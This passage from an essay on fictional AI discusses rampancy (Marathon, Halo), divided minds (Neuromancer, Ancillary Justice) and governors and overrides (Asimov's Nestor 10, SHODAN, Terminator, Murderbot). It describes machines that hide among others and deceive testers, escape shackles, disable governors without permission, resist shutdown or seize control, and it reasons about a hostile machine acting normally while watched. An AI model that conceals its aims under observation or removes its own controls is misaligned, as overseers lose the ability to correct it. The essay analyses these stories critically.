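In *Marathon 2* (1995), set seventeen years later, Durandal takes the player to the S'pht's ruined home world to look for something that might delay a Pfhor attack on Earth. Nobody has ordered it to help humanity. Computer scientists in the games hope that a rampant AI can eventually reach metastability, a final state in which it is still rampant but stable. Durandal is the best candidate, but it still calls itself rampant, and the games never confirm that any AI has become metastable. In physics, a metastable state survives small disturbances but not large ones. If Bungie's writers meant the term in that sense, a strong enough shock could still destabilize a metastable AI. Metastability also would not make the AI obedient to its makers again.

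The people who call Durandal's condition an illness are the people it used to work for. Their diagnosis has an ugly precedent in drapetomania, a mental illness that the American physician Samuel Cartwright proposed in 1851 to explain why enslaved people ran away. On this reading, rampancy is an owner's word for a servant that has noticed its position, which is enough to explain its anger and ambition. But Durandal is not blameless in the games, because it also kidnaps a bystander, which is worse than escaping.

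Bungie released a new *Marathon* in March 2026, a multiplayer game set 99 years after the first. According to *Bungie explains Marathon's graphic retro-futurism aesthetic*, an interview published by Space.com, the new game is not meant to replace the original trilogy. Durandal still controls the ship and now declares that "Escape will make me God", meaning escape from the universe. An AI that grows exponentially would before long outgrow any computer inside the universe.

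The new game changes little about rampancy. MarathonWiki's *Rampancy*, a short entry on a fan site, lists the same three stages and still marks metastability as hypothetical. It also records an official name from the game's files, "Advanced Intelligence Systems Degradation". That name presents rampancy only as deterioration, but a text log quoted by Bullet Points Monthly (2026) pairs "greater intellectual activity" with an "acceleration of destructive impulses". The Bullet Points critic sees rampancy as a kind of spiritual awakening and finds a clearer case of decline among the humans. The player's character moves her mind from one artificial body to another and keeps less of herself each time, which the critic compares to a slow dementia. Bungie is still adding to the story in seasonal updates, so a later one could settle whether Durandal is stable.

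### Cortana's seven years

Bungie's next science fiction series, *Halo*, began in 2001, and one of its tie-in novels used the word "rampancy" in 2003. Another studio, 343 Industries, built the plot of *Halo 4* (2012) around the idea. In the game, rampancy has no named stages, and an AI of Cortana's type begins to think itself to death after about seven years.

Cortana is the adviser and companion of the Master Chief, the soldier the player controls. Its maker, Catherine Halsey, based it on a clone of her own brain. When *Halo 4* opens, Cortana is past its expected seven-year lifespan and has started to glitch. Halopedia, a fan encyclopedia, lists uncontrolled emotion, outbursts of rage, failing abilities and a weakening sense of self among the symptoms. It adds that a rampant AI can resist the symptoms for a time, and that some continue to help people they care about. Cortana does both, isolating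 the most violent parts of itself and later sacrificing itself to save the Master Chief.

Josh Holmes's mother was diagnosed with dementia while he was creative director of *Halo 4*, and her illness influenced how he portrayed Cortana. The player experiences Cortana's rampancy as the gradual loss of a friend, whereas Durandal's rampancy makes it dangerous and rather exciting company.

In *Halo 5* (2015), Cortana has survived by entering the Domain, an ancient store of knowledge that gives it an unlimited lifespan. It speaks clearly again, but it has also decided that AIs should impose peace on the galaxy, and it uses enormous ancient machines to punish anyone who refuses. It recognises its mistake only in *Halo Infinite* (2021), where it apologises to the Master Chief and destroys itself to stop another enemy.

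Whether the Domain cured Cortana depends on what rampancy is. If it is a kind of dementia, the cure worked, and Cortana's disloyalty is a separate change of mind. But according to Halopedia, rampant AIs also often abandon their assigned tasks for agendas of their own, which describes Cortana's conquests in *Halo 5* better than its decline in *Halo 4*. This second account of rampancy also fits *Marathon*, where Durandal always wanted more room to grow. The Domain gives Cortana that room, and Cortana then behaves much like an AI in the jealous stage. The writers may not have intended the parallel, but it suggests that Cortana's short lifespan had been protecting people from it.

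### Guilty Spark alone on its ring

343 Guilty Spark, a small floating sphere in the first *Halo* game, has spent thousands of years alone. A vanished civilisation, the Forerunners, left it in charge of an enormous ring that can stop the Flood, a parasite that feeds on intelligent life. The ring kills everything the Flood could feed on within 25,000 light years. Guilty Spark needs a human to switch on the ring, so it leads the Master Chief to the controls, humming to itself during the fighting. When he learns what the ring does and refuses, Guilty Spark politely orders its machines to kill him and "save the head", because the AI Cortana is stored in his helmet.

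In the terms used earlier, Guilty Spark's goal is intact but its beliefs about people are badly out of date. Its makers built the ring to be fired in exactly this situation, so it has not forgotten its purpose, although critics and fans often attribute its behavior to solitude. It seems to have lost any sense of what other people know or want. It assumes that every human who reaches the ring already understands the weapon and agrees with its use, and it later explains that it didn't mention the consequences because the Master Chief hadn't asked.

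A single question would therefore have exposed the danger. Nobody was there to ask it during the long isolation, and the Master Chief has no reason to suspect such a helpful guide. A learning system whose training has stopped can fail in a comparable way, even if it is not isolated. The world changes while the system's picture of it stays the same, and the system continues to answer with the same confidence.

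There is less evidence that isolation made Guilty Spark strange than its reputation suggests. The player of the first game never sees it in a healthier state. Bungie modelled its manner on the fussy robot C-3PO from *Star Wars* so that its friendliness would hide its deadly plan, and that choice is enough to explain its humming. Novels published after *Halo 3* also changed its history, revealing that it began as a human named Chakas. The Forerunners copied his mind into a machine when he was dying, and blocked his memories when they put him in charge of the ring. Once it recovers those memories, it becomes sane and is horrified by what it did. In this version, its makers damaged its mind at the start, and isolation only allowed the damage to persist.

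### Illness, old age and overload

Lem uses a psychiatric diagnosis to describe a way of working that one person can teach to another or to a machine. *Marathon* portrays rampancy as an illness with stages, which resemble the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's stages of grief. Hers include anger and depression and end in acceptance, much as rampancy is supposed to end in metastability. Rampancy should be easy to detect, since the sadness comes before the violence, but Leela identifies Durandal's condition too late, while she is under attack herself. If the players are right about Strauss, he had noticed it long before and chosen to manage it quietly.

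Cortana's decline should be the easiest of all to foresee, because its lifespan is fixed at about seven years. It is harder to see why it must fail. Dementia destroys brain cells, but a computer program does not wear out, and an exact copy from Cortana's second year would be as healthy as Cortana was then. The plot of *Halo 4* depends on nobody being able to restart Cortana from such a copy. The seven-year limit has no basis in engineering either. Seven recurs throughout Bungie's games, and the number in 343 Guilty Spark's name is seven cubed.

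The only part of rampancy taken from engineering is that computers have limited capacity. A real program that outgrows its memory slows down, loses data or stops, without becoming depressed beforehand. Language models do not outgrow their computers through use, because developers fix a model's size before training it, and answering questions ordinarily leaves the numbers inside it unchanged. Bungie combined an engineering limit with a sequence of human emotions without explaining how they are connected. This dramatic convention is useful because it gives the breakdown a timetable that players can follow.

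Use does not wear a model out, with one modest exception. In February 2023, Microsoft found that very long conversations could confuse its new Bing chatbot, which had been making strange and hostile remarks to users. Microsoft then limited conversations to five exchanges. The confusion did not carry over from one conversation to the next, so users could clear it by starting a new one.

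## Minds split into parts, copies or factions

Durandal and Cortana each go wrong as a single mind. In other stories, the mind is divided from the start, and the trouble comes from what its parts do to one another. Restoring such a mind requires knowing what the whole would be like, and the parts may disagree about that.

### The two halves in "Neuromancer"

In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), a hacker named Case joins a burglary without knowing who planned it. The planner is Wintermute, an AI in Berne that belongs to the Tessier-Ashpools, a reclusive family living on a space station. Wintermute wants the burglars to merge it with the family's other AI, Neuromancer, in Rio de Janeiro.

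Both law and hardware block the union. The Turing police hunt down machines that become too intelligent. In a passage quoted in Angry Bear's *Neuromancer* (2025), a recording of a dead hacker warns Case that the police will wipe any AI as soon as it starts working out how to make itself smarter. He guesses that Case's job is to cut the "hard-wired shackles" that hold this one back. The union also requires someone to speak a password at a terminal in the family's villa. Wintermute tells Case that the hardware would keep it from learning the word even if Case said it aloud.

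LitCharts' study guide to *Neuromancer* compares each AI to a single lobe of a human brain, very capable but restricted. In the novel, Wintermute makes decisions and changes things in the outside world, while Neuromancer is personality and immortality. Pasanek (2015) includes the passage describing this division in a database of metaphors for the mind, under the title *Wintermute was hive mind, decision maker, effecting change in the world outside*.

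Wintermute has no face of its own, so it talks to Case by imitating people he knows. When it needs a leader for the burglary, it finds a shattered ex-soldier named Corto and builds a new personality, Armitage, on top of his old one. Armitage is efficient and almost blank. Halfway through the job he collapses back into Corto, and Wintermute kills him.

Neuromancer can sustain a personality, which Wintermute failed to do with Corto. It keeps a copy of Linda Lee, Case's murdered girlfriend, on a simulated beach and invites Case to stay there with her. Taciuch, in *Neuromancer Discussion Questions & Issues*, notes that Neuromancer doesn't know her thoughts and cannot stop her running off into the water. It houses her without controlling her, and she is a person rather than a fixed recording like the dead hacker. But Neuromancer has much less reach than Wintermute, and its best chance of stopping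 the burglary is to persuade Case, one of the burglars, to stay on the beach.

Wintermute says it doesn't know why it wants the union. Case concludes that Marie-France Tessier, who commissioned both machines, must have built the compulsion into it. She had planned for her family and its AIs to merge into something like an immortal hive, but her husband strangled her. By escaping its shackles, Wintermute is therefore also obeying her directive, against the law and without the agreement of her surviving family.

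No one clearly has the authority to approve the union. Case points out that Wintermute is a Swiss citizen, although the family's company owns its software and mainframe (The Mind is Metaphor, *Like, I own your brain and what you know*, 2015). The dead hacker finds this very funny. It is also hard to tell which generation is running the company, because family members take turns in frozen sleep. Brians's teaching guide *William Gibson* (2016) directs students to a line about this difficulty. In the end Marie-France's daughter, 3Jane, says the password under pressure from the burglars.

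The merger with Wintermute goes ahead without Neuromancer's consent. Taciuch suggests that Neuromancer resists either because its builders programmed it to or because it does not want to die. The second motive fits the plot well. *The Peculiar Dystopian Optimism of William Gibson's Neuromancer* (2022) describes the ending as the death of two separate selves in the birth of a larger consciousness, but Neuromancer has more to lose because it already has a self to give up. In Taciuch's reading, Wintermute has no self until it joins Neuromancer. Wintermute partly agrees, since it refers to itself as "I" only "insofar as I have an 'I'", in a speech reproduced in Cyberartsweb's *Nothing but Component Parts?*.

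In the same speech, Wintermute calls the whole a "potential entity", which means that the union completes a design nobody had ever switched on, rather than restoring an earlier self. Afterwards the new mind tells Case that it is no longer Wintermute but the matrix, the entire computer network. LitCharts' *Chapter 24* infers that it could control almost the whole world, because people depend so much on machines. It shows no interest in doing so. When Case asks what has changed, it replies that nothing has, and that it has found another of its kind in a signal from Alpha Centauri. Marie-France's compulsion drove Wintermute to unite with its other half but gave the united mind no further purpose. By the time of Gibson's sequels, that mind has broken up into many smaller ones.

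### The Doctor's personality in Xoanon

Unlike Wintermute, which is missing a part, Xoanon, the computer in the *Doctor Who* serial "The Face of Evil" (1977), has one too many. The Doctor, a time traveller, lands on a jungle planet where a tribe called the Sevateem believes he is the Evil One, who holds their god captive. The god is Xoanon, the computer of a spaceship that arrived generations earlier. It speaks in the Doctor's voice to the tribe's shaman, Neeva, through an old transceiver. It exults, "At last I shall be free of us," when it hears the Doctor himself.

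The Doctor gradually remembers that he once repaired this computer, Xoanon. He connected it to his own mind and forgot to wipe the copy it took. He had also mistaken its emerging consciousness for a fault. Xoanon woke with his complete personality, then began to develop its own, and the two have been fighting ever since. When confronted, it answers in several voices, including a child's that screams "Who am I?"

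Xoanon has also divided the people around it. The Sevateem descend from the ship's survey team, and their enemies, the Tesh, from its technicians. Both groups worship Xoanon, which keeps them apart in a breeding experiment that has made the Sevateem hardy fighters and given the Tesh psychic powers. The Sevateem's religion is garbled but has a basis in fact, since the Doctor is inside their god and is the reason it suffers.

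The Doctor's first attempt at a cure fails when Xoanon refuses to shut itself down and attacks his mind. During the second, Xoanon seizes control of nearly everyone nearby. Neeva, who is immune because he has lost his faith, fires a weapon at the computer. Xoanon kills him, but the interruption gives the Doctor time to finish removing the copy. Two days later, Xoanon is calm and polite, admits to the breeding experiment and thanks the Doctor.

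This cure depends on the copy of the Doctor's personality having stayed separate from everything else in the machine. But Xoanon's own personality grew up alongside the Doctor's, and it must have formed many of its habits by borrowing from him or resisting him. Those habits would remain after the copy was removed. The serial has to treat the copy as fully separable, because a cure that left Xoanon half like the Doctor would not have fitted into the last episode.

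By the script's own account, there was no healthy Xoanon to recover, although it presents the result as a recovery. Before the repair the machine was only starting to be conscious, and afterwards it shared its mind with the copy of the Doctor's, so the calm Xoanon of the final scenes has never existed alone before. The Doctor also decides what counts as the whole. He has good grounds for calling the copy the intruder, since his own mistake put it there. But if the copy is as complete as he says, he is also removing somebody very like himself, and nobody asks the copy whether it wants to go.

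### GAIA's runaway parts

The game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), by the Dutch studio Guerrilla, comes closest to showing a true reunion. GAIA is an AI that brings Earth back to life after military robots have consumed everything on it. Its designers gave it nine subordinate functions, each with a narrow job. POSEIDON purifies the water, for example, and HEPHAESTUS builds the machines that do the physical work. If an attempt to restore life fails, HADES wipes it out so that GAIA can start again.

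Centuries later, a mysterious signal turns these functions into independent minds. HADES immediately tries to wipe out a living world that has not failed. GAIA destroys itself to stop HADES, and the functions escape. Aloy, the hunter the player controls, eventually defeats HADES, but without GAIA the climate and the seas keep deteriorating. In the sequel, *Horizon Forbidden West* (2022), she finds a backup of GAIA's core and starts capturing the functions so that GAIA can absorb them, but HEPHAESTUS is still free when the game ends.

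HADES becomes a menace while keeping its original goal. Its designers built it to destroy life and relied on GAIA to decide when. HEPHAESTUS likewise keeps making machines, but it responds to human hunters by making some that hunt people. Each function is obeying its own directive, and only GAIA could weigh those directives against one another.

The designers put GAIA in charge, so it is clear who has authority. Reuniting the functions with GAIA restores that arrangement, though this GAIA is a backup and the functions lose the independence they have gained. The games spend little time on that loss, with the biosphere collapsing.

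### A ruler at war with herself

Anaander Mianaai, the ruler in Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice* (2013), has thousands of bodies that share one identity, and no part of her is designed to outrank the others. She has governed an expanding empire, the Radch, for three thousand years. Each of her warships similarly has an AI that acts through "ancillaries", the bodies of captured people whose minds the Radch has overwritten. Breq, the narrator, is the last surviving body of the troop carrier *Justice of Toren*.

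A thousand years before the main story, Anaander ordered the extermination of a people, the Garseddai. Part of her has since turned against conquest and wants to stop making ancillaries. Another part wants the empire to go on as before. Each part is gathering allies and hiding this from the other, because an open war would tear the empire apart.

Anaander's bodies share a mind, but they cannot settle their dispute by comparing notes because they differ in their goals, not just their beliefs. All of them know what happened to the Garseddai, but they disagree about whether to be the kind of ruler who does such things. Each side has also started concealing its thoughts, so the sharing no longer works properly. One faction prefers to blame the Presger, a powerful alien species, for corrupting the other. If that were true, Anaander would be in the same condition as Xoanon, and somebody might cure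 her by removing the foreign part. The novel gives more support to the simpler view that she drew conflicting conclusions from the massacre herself.

*Justice of Toren* is loyal to Anaander, so each of her factions can use it. Different versions of her come aboard and give it secret instructions, and obeying one means deceiving another. HAL's superiors wanted it to carry out both of its orders, but each version of Anaander hopes the other's orders will fail.

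One Anaander interrogates Lieutenant Awn, an officer whom the ship loves. Awn regrets having recently obeyed an order to have civilians shot, and she refuses to help Anaander. On Anaander's order, one of the ship's ancillaries kills Awn, but it then shoots Anaander. The struggle that follows destroys the ship and all but one of its bodies, which spends the next nineteen years as Breq, looking for revenge.

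The ship had briefly split once before. While twenty of its bodies were policing a city, somebody cut their communications, and for a few minutes each had only its own view of the street and didn't know what the others were doing. Breq is now in that state permanently. She still considers herself *Justice of Toren*, although she has lost the ship's other bodies and most of its senses.

At the end of the novel, Breq reaches one of Anaander's palaces and tells several of Anaander's bodies that Anaander is fighting herself. They can't keep pretending not to know, and they begin to kill one another. The trilogy never reunites them. A victory for either side would not bring back the Anaander who ruled before the massacre, because she had the makings of both factions and the winner would be a narrower person.

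### Loyalty to a divided master

A loyal servant follows a person's orders, advances her aims and keeps her from harm. These duties rarely conflict when the master is undivided, so nobody has to ask which of them defines loyalty. They conflict constantly under Anaander, because any order from one faction is likely to frustrate the other's aims, and some orders will get the other's bodies killed. *Justice of Toren* could try to resolve these conflicts with a fixed rule, but the obvious rules all have problems.

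| Rule the ship might follow | Problem |
|---|---|
| Obey the Anaander who spoke last | The ship changes sides whenever a different body comes aboard |
| Obey the larger faction | Nobody can count the factions, because they are hiding |
| Obey Anaander as she was before the split | She ordered the massacre, and she left no instructions for disagreeing with herself |
| Do nothing until she makes up her mind | Doing nothing helps whichever faction is winning |

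Even a better rule would not solve the problem, because somebody has to choose it. Anaander cannot, since the question is which Anaander gets to decide. The ship would have to use its own judgement, which an obedient ship is not supposed to need. The split also makes it hard to call the shooting of Anaander treason, since the opposing Anaander might have wanted to shoot that body herself.

Checking Anaander Mianaai's identity does not help a ship either, because both factions really are her and would pass any honest test. "The Face of Evil" has a lighter version of this problem. The Doctor picks up the transceiver, pretends to be Xoanon and tells Neeva, the shaman, where to lead the surviving Sevateem. Neeva cannot hear the difference because Xoanon has been using the Doctor's voice all along. Xoanon's division also sets its sincere followers against each other, as two tribes fighting for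 the same god. Neeva finally helps to free Xoanon after he has stopped believing in it.

People can serve divided masters, usually by being loyal to an office or a law instead of a person. In 1642 the English Parliament raised an army against Charles I in the king's own name, arguing that his authority was separate from his person. This gave its soldiers something to be loyal to, although only a war settled who spoke for that authority. Radchaai ships cannot make this argument, because their empire has no office of ruler apart from Anaander and no law above her. The ship's predicament is therefore partly a fault in the empire's constitution. If Anaander had laid down in advance how to settle a dispute among her bodies, a loyal ship could have followed that procedure even while she was fighting herself.

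Breq accepts a command from the more peaceful Anaander without forgiving her. In the sequel, *Ancillary Sword* (2014), Breq takes her new ship to where Awn's sister lives, to protect her.

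## Overrides and governors that switch a machine's loyalty

An override is a command, code or device that replaces a machine's own decisions with somebody else's. In many stories, a machine protects people only while a particular part of it works, so its loyalty depends on whoever can reach that part. The governor in *The Murderbot Diaries* is one such part, and removing it leaves the mind intact. Breq, by contrast, looks after Awn's sister without being ordered to.

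### The missing clause in "Little Lost Robot"

In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947), engineers delete half of the First Law. Physicists at an asteroid station called Hyper Base sometimes work in weak gamma radiation, which is safe for a person for half an hour but can destroy a robot's brain. Ordinary robots keep running in to drag the physicists out. Arguing with them doesn't help, because a man who is safe for half an hour might forget and stay for an hour. The government therefore has the manufacturer secretly build a dozen robots whose First Law forbids them to harm a human being but no longer requires them to prevent harm.

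Susan Calvin sees how such a robot could kill. It could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it was quick enough to catch the weight, so letting go would not count as harm. It could then change its mind and let the weight fall, which would be mere inaction. The weakened Law permits each step, even though the two together can kill someone. The full First Law would force the robot to catch the weight.

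One of the altered robots, Nestor 10, pesters the physicist Gerald Black, who swears at it and tells it to go lose itself. It hides among sixty-two ordinary robots of the same model. All the robots look identical and deny being Nestor 10, so Calvin needs a situation in which Nestor 10 will behave differently from the others. In each of her tests, a weight falls towards a seated person and a force beam knocks it aside at the last moment.

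| What is in the robots' way | What should happen | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary robots must rush forward; Nestor 10 may hesitate | All 63 rush forward, ten times in a row |
| Cables that the robots believe will electrocute them | Ordinary robots rush to their deaths; Nestor 10 stays put | No robot moves |
| Harmless infrared rays that Calvin has passed off as deadly gamma rays | Ordinary robots stay put; Nestor 10 recognises the infrared and comes forward | One robot takes two steps |

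The first test fails because Nestor 10 can pretend to be an ordinary robot. Before the second, one of the robots, evidently Nestor 10, persuades the others that a robot destroyed on the way to a rescue would save nobody and could not help anyone later. The ordinary robots accept this argument despite having the full First Law, and they sit still while a man appears to be in mortal danger. For the third test, Calvin stops the robots from conferring. Nestor 10 has learned at Hyper Base to tell one kind of radiation from another, and for a moment it forgets that the others have not. Calvin identifies it by this extra knowledge rather than by its missing First Law clause.

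Nestor 10 then advances on Calvin and forces her to the ground, and Black kills it with a burst of gamma rays. Calvin had warned her colleague Peter Bogert that "all normal life, consciously or otherwise, resents domination." She thinks only the First Law keeps robots servile, because they are stronger than people and in some ways cleverer. Bogert thinks Nestor 10 hid and lied only to obey Black's order, which Black gave with the greatest possible urgency and nobody has the authority to cancel.

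Bogert's explanation covers everything except the attack, because even under the weakened Law, avoiding harm to humans takes priority over any order. Nestor 10 also boasts of its power and intelligence as it approaches, which supports Calvin's view. But the other altered robots are, if anything, friendlier than normal ones, so the missing clause alone cannot have made Nestor 10 violent. Black's insults may have contributed. Calvin still has the other altered robots destroyed.

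Asimov never shows what a robot would be like with no First Law at all. Bogert says that removing the law completely would make the brain unstable, so the engineers can only weaken it. The law is therefore not quite a governor, because they cannot remove it to observe the robot's mind without it.

### Ethics as a separate component

In *System Shock* (1994), a game by the American studio LookingGlass Technologies, a hacker removes the ethical constraints from SHODAN, the AI that runs a corporation's space station. Edward Diego, a corrupt executive, plans to steal an experimental virus from the station and sell it as a weapon. He has caught the hacker, who is the player's character, and offers to drop the charges if the hacker removes the constraints and gives him control of SHODAN. The hacker agrees, receives a brain implant in return and wakes from a six-month coma to find most of the crew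 dead or mutated. SHODAN has taken over the station and regards itself as a god.

Diego wanted SHODAN to do anything he asked, and he assumed it would still obey him without its ethical constraints. But those constraints had apparently given it its reason to obey. In the game's opening, SHODAN announces that it has re-examined its priorities and drawn new conclusions, which suggests that it formed its ambitions after the hack and had not been hiding them. If so, the constraints had been this powerful mind's only reason to care about people, and there was no malice for them to hold back. Indifference doesn't explain why SHODAN enjoys taunting the player, though, and the writers may have just wanted a memorable villain.

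The two-part *Star Trek* story "Descent" (1993) treats ethics as a component that somebody can switch off and on. Data, an android officer on the starship *Enterprise*, has always wanted to feel emotions. His brother Lore disables his ethical program and transmits feelings to him. Data locks up his best friend, the engineer Geordi La Forge. According to the episode summary on the fan site TrekCore, La Forge guesses that Lore is sending only the negative emotions. Data says that his old life was a waste and that he is nobody's puppet any more. He then prepares to experiment on La Forge's brain, with a 60 per cent chance of killing him.

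La Forge pleads with Data, who ignores him. Captain Picard uses a part stolen from one of the guards to send a pulse that restarts the ethical program. When La Forge pleads again, Data hesitates and makes up an excuse to postpone the operation. Lore becomes suspicious and hurts Data, then gives him the extra emotion he begs for. But when Lore orders him to kill Picard, Data refuses because it would be wrong. Lore tries one more burst of feeling, but Data recovers enough to shoot him. The ethical program is enough to restore Data's loyalty even while Lore is still transmitting.

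Memory Alpha, a *Star Trek* encyclopedia written by fans, reports that the cult leader David Koresh inspired this part of the story. The comparison fits Lore's other followers better than it fits Data. They are Borg, cyborgs who lost their shared purpose when they became individuals, and Lore won them over by offering a new one, without having to switch off their consciences as he did Data's.

Data approves of whichever state he is in, so his own opinion cannot settle which one is really him. A better reason to trust the restored Data is that he had held his old values for years and the new ones only while Lore was feeding him anger. Another is that after his rescue he is willing to destroy the chip that would let him feel, because of what emotions made him do to La Forge. La Forge persuades him to keep it until he is ready.

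### Two reprogrammed Terminators

A governor controls what a machine does without changing its goals, whereas reprogramming can replace those goals. The reprogrammed T-800 android in *Terminator 2* (1991) protects the boy John Connor and has no hidden desire to kill him. Curtin notes in *Apocalypse Delayed* that it has the same maker as the T-1000, the android hunting John, but the opposite objective.

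The rebels have also made the T-800 obey John, who soon forbids it to kill anyone. It takes the order literally, shooting a guard in the legs and saying that the man will live. In a longer cut of the film, John and his mother Sarah open its head and reset a switch that its makers had used to stop it from learning. Curtin writes that the T-800 learns not to kill and also learns human emotion to a significant degree.

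At the end of *Terminator 2*, the T-800 decides that it must be destroyed, because its chip could be used to build the network that will start a war against humanity. John orders it to stay, and it disobeys. The film supports reading this as the first thing it does freely, but also as part of its mission, since preventing the war protects John and the rebels may have ranked his safety above his orders. Even here it is not entirely free, because it cannot destroy itself and has to ask Sarah to lower it into molten steel.

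In *Terminator 3* (2003), the protector is another android of this type. It killed John in the future, and his wife then had it reprogrammed and sent it back to protect their younger selves. A more advanced machine, the T-X, infects it and turns it against John. John reminds it that its mission is to keep him alive. It replies that its desires are irrelevant because it is a machine, but as the two commands compete, it smashes a car instead of him and then shuts itself down. When it restarts, it is loyal to him again.

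In *Terminator 3*, the T-X takes control of another android without erasing its mission. The rebels in *Terminator 2* reprogrammed their T-800 more thoroughly, and it never shows any sign of its old goal. The android in *Terminator 3* resists the T-X to defend its mission, but someone else had also installed that mission, against its makers' wishes. Viewers see one intervention as a rescue and the other as corruption mainly because of who benefits.

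### Murderbot without its governor

The narrator of Martha Wells's *All Systems Red* (2017) is a SecUnit, a security android with some human tissue, which a company hires out to planetary survey teams. About four years before the story begins, it freed itself by hacking its governor module, which relays commands and punishes disobedience. It privately calls itself Murderbot. It says it could have become a mass murderer, but then it discovered it could access the company's entertainment channels. It has since gone through almost 35,000 hours of films, serials, books, plays and music.

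Murderbot also keeps doing its job. When a huge creature bursts out of the ground and seizes a scientist named Bharadwaj, Murderbot drags her from the creature's mouth and shoves itself in instead. During the rescue, it ignores the governor's commands without reading them. It opens its helmet so that her terrified colleague, Volescu, can see a human face, and talks to him all the way out of the crater. When it watches the recording later, it is amazed that it asked him whether he had children.

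Murderbot tells Mensah, the team's leader, that its emergency instructions include calming victims. It adds that SecUnits need organic parts because part of their job is to ignore the automated systems when those systems make mistakes. The company therefore pays for a machine with its own judgement and then fits it with a device that punishes it for disobeying.

Soon after rescuing Bharadwaj, Murderbot finds an "abort" order in the channel that is supposed to control its governor. It assumes the order is a glitch, but a rival survey team, GrayCris, has hacked the expedition's central computer. A working governor might have forced Murderbot to leave Bharadwaj to die.

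The scientists eventually find out that their SecUnit is free and that it once killed 57 people. It still had its governor module at the time, and the module did not prevent the killings. Murderbot says it hacked the module so that it would not kill like that again. In the sequel, *Artificial Condition* (2018), it learns that somebody's sabotage software caused the massacre.

GrayCris has meanwhile used override modules to turn another expedition's SecUnits against the people they were guarding. One of these SecUnits plants a module in Murderbot's neck. Once the module loads, GrayCris will control everything Murderbot does. Murderbot's hacked governor doesn't protect it, because the override controls its decisions directly rather than through punishment. Murderbot warns the scientists that they have to kill it. When they don't, it shoots itself in the chest, and they remove the module before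 it finishes loading.

The scientists can learn more from the shooting than from the rescue, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose they start out thinking their SecUnit is equally likely to be kind or hostile underneath. If its governor worked, it would have to rescue Bharadwaj either way, so they would learn nothing from the rescue. If it had no governor, and a kind SecUnit would rescue her nine times in ten but a hostile one only one time in ten, the rescue would raise the chance that theirs is kind from 50 to 90 per cent.

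But a hostile SecUnit would also have a reason to act normally, because the company would cut it up if it found out that the SecUnit was free. If a hostile SecUnit would carry out the rescue six times out of ten, a rescue raises the chance that it isn't hostile only to 60 per cent. Nestor 10 rushes forward with the other robots for the same reason. Shooting itself doesn't help a machine keep a secret. Murderbot might have shot itself out of horror at losing control again, but it first told the scientists that they were in danger.

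They mostly decide to trust it. Mensah later buys its contract so it can live freely at her home, but it dislikes having other people decide its future and slips away on a cargo ship. In *Exit Strategy* (2018), it comes back to rescue her from GrayCris, although it no longer works for her.

The first season of the television version, *Murderbot* (2025), keeps the hacked governor, the soap operas, the override and the self-inflicted shot. Murderbot leaves at the end of both versions. The main change is that the company first takes it back, wipes its memory and puts it under control again, so its friends have to recover its memories before it can choose to go. This makes the company's control more frightening than in the book, where Murderbot wakes up with its memories intact and its governor still disabled.

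### What the mind underneath must be like

Removing a restraint can reveal malice only if the mind already had hostile wishes while the restraint was working. Calvin assumes such wishes exist because living things resent being dominated. Animals have an evolutionary reason to resist control, but a manufactured mind would need another source of resentment. Its makers might have copied it from people, or the machine might have learned it from being sworn at, as Nestor 10 may have done. Even without resentment, removing a restraint is dangerous if it is the machine's only reason to treat people well.

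The claim that only an unforced machine can be loyal combines a definition with a prediction. By definition, obedience under threat of punishment is not loyalty, which seems right for people and for Murderbot. The prediction is that the machine will keep protecting people once the threat is gone, which is true only if it already cares about them. In Wells's stories, Murderbot may care about people because it has human tissue, because it has spent years watching stories about them, or because its new clients treat it with unusual kindness.

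Murderbot's loyalty is arguably freer than the T-800's, even though Murderbot did not choose any of these influences. Nobody chooses their upbringing either, and people still distinguish a loyal friend from a frightened employee. Murderbot can also question its attachment to the scientists, complain about it and leave. The T-800 shows no comparable independence before its last scene, and perhaps not even then.

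The *Terminator* films and "Descent" mostly avoid the question of whether a machine has a hidden self. Data becomes cruel when one program stops and decent again when it restarts, and the T-800 protects whoever its latest programmers told it to protect. Such machines have no secret loyalty for a governor to suppress, and the important question is who can access their programming.

A governor that works perfectly will also enforce a bad master's orders. David Weber's "Miles to Go" (1995) is set in Keith Laumer's *Bolo* universe, where the heroes are intelligent tanks. Their builders include a program that erases a tank's mind if it refuses an authorised order. When a tank called Nike refuses a traitorous officer's orders, the program erases its mind. The military later changes what triggers the program in newer models.

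A governor protects people from a hostile machine, but whoever controls the governor can turn the machine against them. The owners cannot easily tell which danger is greater, because a governed machine behaves in much the same way whatever it wants. Mensah's team has better evidence of what Murderbot wants only because Murderbot removed its governor, without permission, long before they hired it.

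## Talking a machine down

Captain Picard rescued Data by sending a signal that restarted his ethical program, but heroes who cannot reach a machine's programming have to try talking to it. Talking a dangerous machine down means stopping it with words alone, whether it then recovers, yields or destroys itself. Captain James T. Kirk of the original *Star Trek* series did this so often that Rowland (2012), in *Kirk Your Enthusiasm (5)*, calls him "the greatest Computer Admonisher of them all".

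Talking a machine down seldom helps the machine. Words alone restore only two of the eight machines in the table, the computer in *WarGames* and the Iron Giant. Norman also goes back to useful work, but only after Kirk's crew reprogram it.

| Machine | What the words do | What becomes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Norman, "I, Mudd" (1967) | Pose a paradox | Shuts down; the crew later reprogramme it |
| Nomad, "The Changeling" (1967) | Turn its goal against it | Destroys itself |
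| M-5, "The Ultimate Computer" (1968) | Convince it that it is a murderer | Shuts itself down |
| Landru, "The Return of the Archons" (1967) | Turn its goal against it | Destroys itself |
| WOPR, *WarGames* (1983) | Lead it to new evidence | Recovers |
| Bomb 20, *Dark Star* (1974) | Make it doubt its senses | Waits, then explodes |
| QT-1, "Reason" (1941) | Nothing | Keeps its beliefs and does its job |
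| The Iron Giant (1999) | Appeal to what it wants to be | Recovers |

### Norman and the liar sentence

In "I, Mudd", an android called Norman hijacks Kirk's starship, the *Enterprise*, and takes it to a planet of 200,000 androids. Their makers came from another galaxy and died out after their sun exploded. *Star Trek the Original Series I, Mudd* (2016) recounts that this left the androids without a purpose until a swindler named Harry Mudd landed and gave them somebody to serve. After studying Mudd, the androids conclude that humans are too greedy to roam the galaxy freely. They plan to serve people so well that people cannot do without them, much like the robots in "With Folded Hands".

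Spock, Kirk's first officer, works out that Norman coordinates all the other androids, so the crew only need to disable him. They practise on the ordinary androids, two of which seize up after Spock speaks to them. Reactor's *Star Trek Re-Watch* (2010) quotes him telling one that he loves it and the other that he hates it because the two are identical.

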